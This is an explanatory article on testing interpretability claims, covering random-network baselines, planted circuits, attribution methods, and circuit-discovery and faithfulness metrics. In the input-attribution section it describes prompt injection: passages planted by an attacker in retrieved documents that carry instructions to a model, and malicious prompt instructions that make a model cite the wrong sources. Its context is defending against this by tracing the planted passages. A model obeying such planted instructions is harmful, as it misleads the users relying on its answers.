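Researchers can detect a spurious explanation by repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. If they get an equally good explanation, the original one is weak evidence of what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects many such failures of methods such as saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features.

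The paper turns this check into a statistical test. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the real model and for B random networks. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real model) ÷ (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the real model, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however many random networks are used. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

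One experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Using 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained probes on each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomised copies. The random layers presumably preserved enough information about the words for a probe to detect ones like "wonderful" or "dreadful". When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, they did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

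Researchers had found that probes could read a place's location from a model's activations for its name, and they took this as a sign that the model had learned something like a map. A later test used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and randomised everything except the learned numbers that represent each token at the start. Probes could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from those numbers alone, and about 38% after the numbers had passed through the random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better. The trained layers had therefore computed some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

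Researchers can also randomise a single block to test whether a finding depends on it, or shuffle the labels to test whether a probe is merely fitting noise. Several of these checks need no retraining and at most one extra run of the model, so they are practical even for large models. However, the paper calls passing such a test a low bar. A pass is evidence that the result depends on training, but the explanation may still be wrong.

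### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a network around a known algorithm, then check an explanation of the network against that algorithm. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into a working transformer. Most of the transformer's weights are zero, and it has no superposition, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail on an ordinary model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic test networks by training them to follow a known circuit. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a part of the network, and training then repeated the following procedure:

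1. Take two inputs and run both the algorithm and the network on each.
2. Pick one step, such as finding the repeated name, and copy its result from the second run into the first. Do the same with the activations of the matching part of the network.
3. Penalise the network if its output now differs from the algorithm's.
4. Swap activations in a part of the network that has no assigned step, and penalise any change in the output.

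An earlier version of this training left out the last step. A network could then pass even if unassigned parts did some of the computation, which would have made the answer key wrong.

The collection contains 86 small transformers, including one that runs a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five automated methods for finding circuits. Because the correct circuits were known, they could separate two methods that an earlier study had struggled to rank (p ≈ 0.0004). Researchers can also use the networks to test the scores by which they judge circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that a common faithfulness score sometimes ranked the planted circuit below one that reproduced the network's behaviour less well.

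These networks each perform one task and have too few features to show superposition, so a method's success on them is only weak evidence that it will work on a large model. Failure is more informative, because researchers have little reason to trust a method on a large model if it can't recover a known circuit from a tiny one.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Researchers can test an explanation of an existing model, which can't be given a known mechanism in advance, by using the explanation to predict what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Their circuit implied that the model would make more mistakes if the text mentioned Mary a second time, and it did.

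However, an explanation can predict a model's behavior correctly and still be wrong about what causes it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that several rules could solve perfectly, with the rules giving different answers only on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers could predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar inputs from its attention patterns on familiar ones. But when they ablated the parts of the model responsible for these patterns, they found that some of the patterns suppressed the rule they predicted.

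*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) combines prediction with intervention. The method identifies the mechanism behind a model's correct answers on familiar inputs. It then checks whether the model uses the same mechanism on each unfamiliar input and, if so, predicts that the model will answer correctly. The paper tests this on five tasks, including the Mary and John task, and finds that such mechanisms robustly predict whether the model's answers are correct.

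*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for any interpretability claim. The claim must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism even when inputs change somewhat. It must also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate failures.

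Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for "doctor". The model uses the masculine "El doctor". A researcher might find a neuron that causes this output in a model whose training data contained only male doctors and no other men. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both readings fit any data like the training data, so repeating the analysis on similar data won't show which is right. They make different predictions only for new cases, such as a female doctor or a male nurse.

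Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their requirements, and none meets all three. They judge that sparse autoencoders are not reproducible and that attention patterns meet none of the requirements. Concept bottleneck models, which base their decisions on concepts chosen by experts, are rated falsifiable but not predictive. Probing is the only family they rate as clearly reproducible, and they give it a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they overlap with the views in the Barez survey because Fazl Barez worked on both. The BERT experiment shows that reproducibility alone is weak evidence for an explanation, because a probe can reach the same accuracy every time without detecting anything the model learned.

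### When several explanations fit

The translation example is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence fits only one explanation or several equally well. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look, weigh and feel the same, so nobody could say which is which without a magnet. The researchers use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests cannot distinguish.

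*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny model that receives an input of 0 or 1 and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. The model outputs 1 if either part is 1. The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both, or neither. A common way to test a circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check whether the output is still correct. When the input is 1, A alone, B alone, and both together all pass.

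The researcher can test the circuits with a different kind of intervention, by giving the model an input of 0, forcing one part to 1, and comparing the result with what each circuit predicts. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are the same size and play identical roles.

| | Input 1, no intervention | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
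| Circuit with A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the model in every column. Adding tests like these can only narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would tell the candidates apart. The paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations, instead of picking one, until someone finds those interventions.

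The problem can come from backup parts or from giving a method too much freedom. For example, a flexible probe or feature-finding method can fit the same activations in many ways. Researchers can address this second source by restricting which explanations count, for instance by requiring simpler probes. More data from the same kind of inputs may not help in either case. For example, more sentences about male doctors would not make the translation neuron any less ambiguous.

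### Matching the claim to the evidence

An explanation can go beyond the evidence even when there is no competing explanation. Pearl's ladder, which runs from correlation through intervention to counterfactuals, helps researchers avoid this mistake. Joshi and colleagues apply it to a model that refuses some requests.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of prompts when a certain activation pattern is strong and 10% when it is weak. A probe can use the pattern to predict refusal, but the pattern may not cause it. Earlier layers might, for example, detect aggressive wording and separately produce both the pattern and the refusal. The probability of refusal when the pattern occurs naturally, p(refusal | pattern), can therefore be high even if the probability when a researcher sets the pattern, p(refusal | do(pattern)), is not.

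Suppose that setting the pattern to strong raises the refusal rate from 20% to 50% on 1,000 test prompts. This is evidence from the ladder's middle rung. It doesn't show that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will stop a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards. The rise could come from 400 prompts on which the model switched to refusing and 100 on which it switched to complying. The average therefore doesn't show whether the intervention would have prevented one particular harmful answer, which would be evidence from the top rung.

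Some researchers think this demands too much. On their pragmatic view, a method is good if it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not it has found the model's real variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to actual use only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail in use. They point to probes that stop working on new kinds of data and to edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question. The pragmatic standard seems adequate for a tool that developers can keep checking against real results, but it is much weaker support for a safety claim about untested situations.

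### An audit of ten papers

Every causal claim about a model depends on assumptions. A researcher who patches a head and attributes the change in output to a particular circuit assumes, among other things, that patching didn't activate a dormant parallel route. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether ten papers state such assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, which matches a network's parts to the steps of a simpler algorithm. The ten include the Mary and John paper and two well-known Anthropic papers on sparse autoencoders. One person coded each paper on four points.

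| Point | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit but without a stated basis, 8 implicit |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with none |
| Test that could falsify the claim | 0 with a full test, 3 with a partial one, 7 with none |
| Using a performance score as causal evidence without stating the assumptions behind it | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

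The two papers that distinguished scores from assumptions were critiques of interpretability methods. Lin and Liu sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification." A circuit can score well on faithfulness even when another circuit that nobody examined explains the behaviour equally well.

Some of the coding is debatable. Six papers discussed their assumptions in part, and it is unusual to expect a dedicated section in a field that has no such convention. Wang and colleagues' Mary and John paper is coded as having no falsifying test, although they used their circuit to predict new errors, apparently because the category covers only tests of the assumptions themselves.

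Ten hand-picked papers also can't show how common the problem is, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. Even with a random sample of ten, finding no dedicated section in any of them would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that several of the field's most influential papers made causal claims without setting out what those claims depended on.

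A larger check, of 30 papers, adds less evidence than its size suggests. Two people coded the papers from their titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and found no dedicated section in any of them. But an abstract would rarely contain such a section, so this result is almost no evidence about the papers themselves. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

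Lin and Liu propose a remedy that doesn't depend on these counts. They want papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the Mary and John circuit, the assumptions would be that the circuit contains every route by which the model solves the task, that patching activates no other routes, and that the score difference captures the behaviour. The first would be false if a part of GPT-2 small outside the circuit's 26 heads also helped to choose the name. Lin and Liu accept that such lists could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to check that papers state what finding would count against each assumption.

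## Can an answer be traced to particular words in the prompt?

Input attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. It doesn't try to describe the model's mechanism, so it avoids many of the assumptions behind a circuit. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. About 71% had used attribution, with 16 techniques among them, and 44% of all respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

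### Gradients

The simplest scores come from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input number changes. A passage's score can be the total size of the gradients for all the numbers that represent its tokens.

A gradient can be zero even for an input that determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

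Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, or zeros in place of a token's numbers. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies by the distance between them:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The calculation typically takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

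### Two words that work together

The Shapley value, which earlier divided credit between two attention heads, can also divide it among words. For n words, the score of word i is

φ_i = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

S runs over every subset of the words other than word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

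Given the prompt "At the fair she ate a hot dog with", a model continues with "mustard". The table gives invented scores for "mustard", measured relative to its score when both "hot" and "dog" are missing. The researcher deletes the missing words in one version and replaces them in the other, using "corn" for "hot" and "salad" for "dog".

| Words kept | Text with deletion | Score | Text with replacement | Score |
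|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | ate a with | 0 | ate a corn salad with | 0 |
| "hot" | ate a hot with | 1 | ate a hot salad with | 0 |
| "dog" | ate a dog with | 0 | ate a corn dog with | 4 |
| Both | ate a hot dog with | 5 | ate a hot dog with | 5 |

With deletion, "hot" adds 1 point by itself, "dog" adds 0, and the two together add 5. "Hot" adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. "Dog" adds 0 or 4, so its value is 2. Each word gets half of the 4 points that arise only when both are present, and a reader cannot tell from the scores alone that "dog" adds nothing by itself.

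With replacement, "hot" adds 0 or 1 and gets a score of 0.5, while "dog" adds 4 or 5 and gets 4.5. The more important word in one calculation is nearly irrelevant in the other. The arithmetic is correct in both, but the results differ because one calculation compares "hot dog" with a gap in the sentence and the other compares it with "corn salad".

This choice weakens the best-known argument for Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced a popular version called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that only one way of dividing credit additively has three desirable properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen how to calculate v.

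Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how much depends on that decision. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of each patient. The model ignored seven of the ten, but a SHAP-style calculation still gave them credit because it filled in missing measurements using similar patients. A measurement could therefore receive credit for being correlated with one the model used. An auditor who wanted to know whether the model used a patient's sex could have drawn the wrong conclusion. With a fixed baseline, all seven scored zero.

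Two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Shapley values give each input half, because neither raises the output until the other has risen too. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

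### Saliency maps that ignored the network

In image recognition, researchers often display attribution scores as a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the random-weights check to these maps. They randomised the network step by step, from the output layer backwards, and redrew the maps each time. Maps of plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even after the whole network was random. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

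With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, largely because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. However, randomising only the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores and reduced their rank correlation with the original scores to about zero, which anyone judging the map by eye could have missed.

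The test's result depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random network. The 2018 experiments are still good evidence against trusting a map just because it looks sensible, but they don't show that guided backpropagation always produces maps that are independent of the model.

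### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model only adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

In an invented example with one input, a bank's model scores loan applicants by income. The baseline income of £20,000 scores 0 and an applicant earning £50,000 scores 1, so completeness requires the attribution for income to be 1. In one version of the model, the score rises steadily and is still rising at £50,000. In another, it peaks at 1.2 for an income of £45,000 and is falling by £50,000. A small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first version and lower it in the second, but the attribution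 is the same in both. The researchers use linearity to extend this construction to models with many inputs.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the example and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

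Suppose that a user then tries to tell from the attribution alone whether the score is rising or falling. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of recognising a rising score, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. For any rule the user might adopt,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than chance. The same limit applies when a user wants to know whether the model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An attribution may still be right for a particular model, but the user needs more information about the model to know that.

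Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, because real networks might be simpler than the theorem's worst cases. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

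Narrower questions do have reliable answers. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all these methods work on linear models. A user can also change the input and run the model again. If the model's output can change at most L times as fast as a feature, n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of at least ε with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

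For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a 92% chance. When features may matter only in combination, the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%.

### Prompts with hundreds of passages

The direct way to test whether a passage in the prompt influenced a language model's answer is to delete it and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. Leave-one-out attribution repeats this for every passage. The results are easy to interpret, but a prompt with 200 retrieved passages takes 200 extra runs, and the method can miss the influence of passages that lead to the same answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asks for the release date of a television series. One passage gives the date, and another, planted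 by an attacker, contains an instruction to output the same date. Deleting either passage barely changes the answer's likelihood because the other is still there.

Testing each passage alone has the opposite weakness, since it can miss passages that support an answer only in combination. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. Shapley values can handle both cases but need too many runs. ContextCite needs fewer. It deletes random sets of sentences and fits a simple linear model to the results, according to *SelfCite* (2025). Wang, Zou and colleagues found that ContextCite did less well on long prompts.

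Their own system narrows the search in stages. To find the five most influential passages out of 200, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group and keeps the best five. It then halves those groups and repeats until each contains one passage, which takes at most six rounds. A passage like the one about Alice and Bob matters only when its partner is present, so when the system averages a passage's contributions over different combinations, it uses only the largest contributions, for instance the top 20%. The scores therefore no longer divide up the output as Shapley values do, but this matters little to someone looking for the passage responsible.

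In one test, the system found 89% of the malicious passages that an attack had inserted among retrieved documents. This test is some of the best evidence for input attribution because the researchers knew which passages they had planted. The system also identified the joke comment that had led Google's AI Overviews to recommend putting glue on pizza. Asking a model to cite its own sources takes less computation, but Wang, Zou and colleagues found that malicious instructions in the prompt could make it cite the wrong ones.

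Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that leave-one-out scores can be estimated without running the model once for each token. Their algorithm estimates all the scores to within an error proportional to ε using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε model evaluations, however long the prompt is. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. Each evaluation also has to compute derivatives. The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that the effects of complicated interactions among tokens shrink quickly. The researchers found signs of stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on a simple retrieval task. They removed tokens by gradually reducing the attention paid to them, and the model may not be stable when tokens are removed in other ways.

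Long chains of thought also make tracing difficult because a passage may influence the answer indirectly, through an early reasoning step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence of each piece of text on later pieces. On two datasets, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

### Checking the scores, and comparing methods

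Outside such planted tests, nobody has a list of the words that mattered. Researchers usually delete the high-scoring words and check that the output changes, or keep only those words and check that it stays the same. Both tests can produce unnatural text, and the model's response to broken sentences may be weak evidence of how it handled the original.

A softer test hides each word with a probability based on its score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this test can favor methods with higher average scores, because more of the prompt remains to preserve the output. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.2, the test keeps about 60 words of a 100-word prompt for the first and 20 for the second. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number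 of words. With this change, no method dominated on Llama and Mistral models when tested on whether the retained words were enough to preserve the output.

Models can also answer from memory. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), this limits how much the output changes when researchers remove the source text. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a different test, which pairs a passage containing the answer with an irrelevant one and checks which passage the attribution method credits. But a model that can answer from memory may not use either passage. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) distinguishes passages that influenced a statement from passages that support it, and a good citation may support a statement without having influenced it.

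Different methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. It adds that disagreement is informative only when the methods measure the same output and treat missing inputs the same way. Otherwise, the two calculations for "hot dog" would count as evidence against each other.

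Even a single method can give unstable results. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked the words in ten sentences by how much attention they received in ten slightly altered copies of a model. The average correlation between the copies' rankings was only 0.637. Attention weights are also a doubtful measure of influence, since they work well for some models and very badly for others.

Attribution is therefore most useful for shortlisting passages, for example when a developer is looking for the source of a wrong answer or an injected instruction. The developer can then delete those passages, separately and together, and see whether the answer changes.

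### Same scores, different mechanisms

Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical scores to any two networks that produce the same output for every input. This keeps irrelevant implementation details from affecting the scores, but it also prevents the scores from showing how a network computes its output. A model could choose "Mary" by discarding the repeated name, or by counting the names and picking the rarer one. If the two procedures gave the same outputs after every possible deletion, their leave-one-out and deletion-based Shapley scores would also be the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a basic limit of methods that study only inputs and outputs.

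Part of an answer's cause may lie outside the prompt. For "The capital of France is", a correct attribution would probably highlight "capital" and "France". But the model learned the connection between those words and "Paris" in training, and scoring the prompt's words can't show which parts of the network supply that connection.

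## Can the parts of the network responsible for an answer be found?

Researchers use circuit discovery to look for the parts of a network that supply an answer. They choose a narrow task and search for a small set of components and connections that can still perform it when the rest of the network is disabled. The usual example is the Mary and John task, which researchers call indirect object identification (IOI) because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for it in GPT-2 small by hand in 2022.

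Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can treat it as a set of separate connections, or edges, from each component to every later one, and change the signal on a single edge. An attention head has three inputs. The query and key determine which positions it attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when these inputs are counted separately.

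### From path patching to automatic search

Wang and colleagues used path patching, which measures how much one component affects the answer through a particular route. To test the route from head A to a later head B, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and save every activation.
2. Run the original sentence again with A's output taken from the other run. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, so that the change can't reach B through them, and save what B now computes.
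3. Run the original sentence once more with B's saved activation in place, and let everything after B compute as usual.
4. Compare the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" with the normal gap.

The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They first patched routes that led straight to the final scores and found the name mover heads. They then patched routes into those heads' queries and found the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Patching routes into these led them to the heads that detect the repetition. At every stage, a person had to decide which heads mattered enough to follow. Nobody can test all the routes, because a signal can pass through or skip each layer's heads and MLP block in 26 ways. Over 12 layers, that makes 26^12 routes, or about 95 quadrillion.

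ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery, tests individual edges instead of whole routes. It starts at the output and moves backwards, replacing each edge's signal with the one from an altered prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays disabled for the rest of the search. Otherwise ACDC restores it. For GPT-2 small, this takes up to 32,491 tests, each over a batch of prompts.

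Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v,

effect ≈ (a_u − a′_u) · ∂M/∂x_v.

Here a_u is u's output on the original prompt, a′_u is its output on the altered one, x_v is the input that v reads, and M is the output measure, such as the gap between "Mary" and "John". As an invented example, suppose u's output is (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the altered one, and the gradient of M with respect to x_v is (0.8, −0.2). The estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 1.3. Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation give an estimate for every edge in the model.

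The formula is a first-order estimate, so it treats the model's output as changing linearly between the two prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that it approximates the true effects poorly. A variant called EAP-IG addresses this with a technique from integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several steps between the altered and original prompts (five in *MIB*).

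Learned masks turn the search into a training problem. Each edge gets a number m between 0 and 1 and carries the mixture

m × original signal + (1 − m) × replacement signal.

Training adjusts all these numbers together, pushing as many as possible to 0 while keeping the output close to the intact model's. The edges whose numbers stay high form the circuit.

The methods can give different results even in a simple case, such as when two heads each supply "Mary" and one copy is enough. Patching either head alone has no effect, and a gradient taken on the normal run would be zero for both. ACDC disables whichever head it tests first, which makes the other indispensable, so it keeps the other. A learned mask would probably also keep only one, and its starting values could determine which. EAP-IG can score both heads as important, since both go from absent to present along the path it averages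 over. The circuits that ACDC and the mask return would work, but they would leave out a head that the model also uses.

### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers replace the signals outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. Mueller and colleagues define normalised faithfulness as

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) ÷ (M(whole model) − M(nothing)),

where M(nothing) is the result with every component's signal replaced. Take invented numbers again. The whole model prefers "Mary" by 3.5, the model with everything replaced prefers "John" by 0.5, and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 2.7. The faithfulness is (2.7 + 0.5) ÷ (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.80. A circuit that left out the heads pushing against "Mary" might reach 4.3 and score 1.2, which is further from the model's behaviour than a score of 0.9.

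Wang and colleagues used a ratio without the subtraction and reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's score difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used the same circuit but changed details of the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace signals on edges, not the outputs of whole heads | Substantially higher |
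| Use signals from another sentence, not an average over many | Lower |
| Replace signals at every word position, not only at those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement | Higher |
| Use sentences that begin "John and Mary", not "Mary and John" | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with specific edges at specific word positions, gave a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that this result would have made Wang's team much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

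The result in the last row of the table comes from how the percentages are averaged. Suppose the model's score difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. The circuit's average is 98% of the model's, but the percentages for the two sentences are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. The real data contained outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. Even the ordinary sentences varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

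Some of this sensitivity arises because different ways of removing a signal test different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the position of each token. Setting that edge to zero destroys the position information, so by this test the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its signal with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so under this second test the edge can be left out. An earlier study had concluded that three automated methods failed to recover the right circuit, but it had defined that circuit by setting signals to zero, while the methods swapped signals between prompts. When Miller and colleagues used swapping for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

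For the Mary and John task, replacing signals with zeros tests how the model comes to produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences tests how it selects the right name. Both tests are reasonable, but a figure of 87% means little unless the researcher says which one it comes from.

### Choosing between two circuits

A score could be unreliable in absolute terms and still rank circuits correctly, which is enough for a search. Geng and colleagues tested this by running EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned-mask method called Edge-SP on four tasks in small language models. The tasks were IOI, completing a range of years with a later year (Greater-Than), completing the documentation of a Python function, and completing acronyms. The researchers ran each method 30 times per task and took a circuit from each run that was exactly the same size as the published one.

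Researchers scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the intact model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the Greater-Than task, a valid year. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits that the same method had found for the same task, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second test.

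| Method | Pairs ranked wrongly | Average loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 percentage points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 |

These figures are for replacement signals taken from other prompts, the least disruptive of the three options the researchers tried. The faithfulness score was wrong in 19% to 46% of pairs when they used average signals instead, and in 38% to 44% when they used zeros. Changing the formula helped little. Two other common scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for the main score when the researchers pooled the methods.

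The losses in the table are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so some of the circuits that scored worse may be as good as the others. The two tests can also disagree simply because a tiny shift in probability can flip an answer that was nearly tied, while a larger shift elsewhere may flip nothing.

A second experiment, which used no search method, produced some larger errors. Geng and colleagues replaced some parts of the published circuits with parts from outside them, keeping the circuits the same size. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score ranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs wrongly, depending on the task. Of those 2,879 errors, 333 led to a loss of at least five percentage points. In the Greater-Than comparison that used zeros, the score was wrong in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points, but the two tests in that comparison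 used different replacement signals.

A circuit's score may be misleading because replacing the signals outside the circuit also changes what the parts inside it receive, an effect called context distortion. A circuit may score well because it still works on unusual inputs, while a better one may score badly because it depends on signals the test has removed.

To check this, they selected 100 cases in which the score was wrong on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged, gave some excluded edges back the signals those edges carry in the intact model, and recalculated the scores. For each case they tried up to 50 random selections of edges, and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They succeeded in 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges, typically the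 edges leading into a single component, was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals caused many of the wrong rankings. It is somewhat weaker than the 96% figure suggests, because with 50 attempts some selections could have succeeded by luck, even with the second set of prompts as a check. Restoring the signals also doesn't provide a better score, because they come from the whole model and may contain information that the circuit could never have computed. Geng and colleagues therefore use them only for diagnosis, and leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

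### Many circuits that work perfectly

Even if the score were reliable, more than one circuit might get a perfect score. This is the problem of identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could try every circuit.

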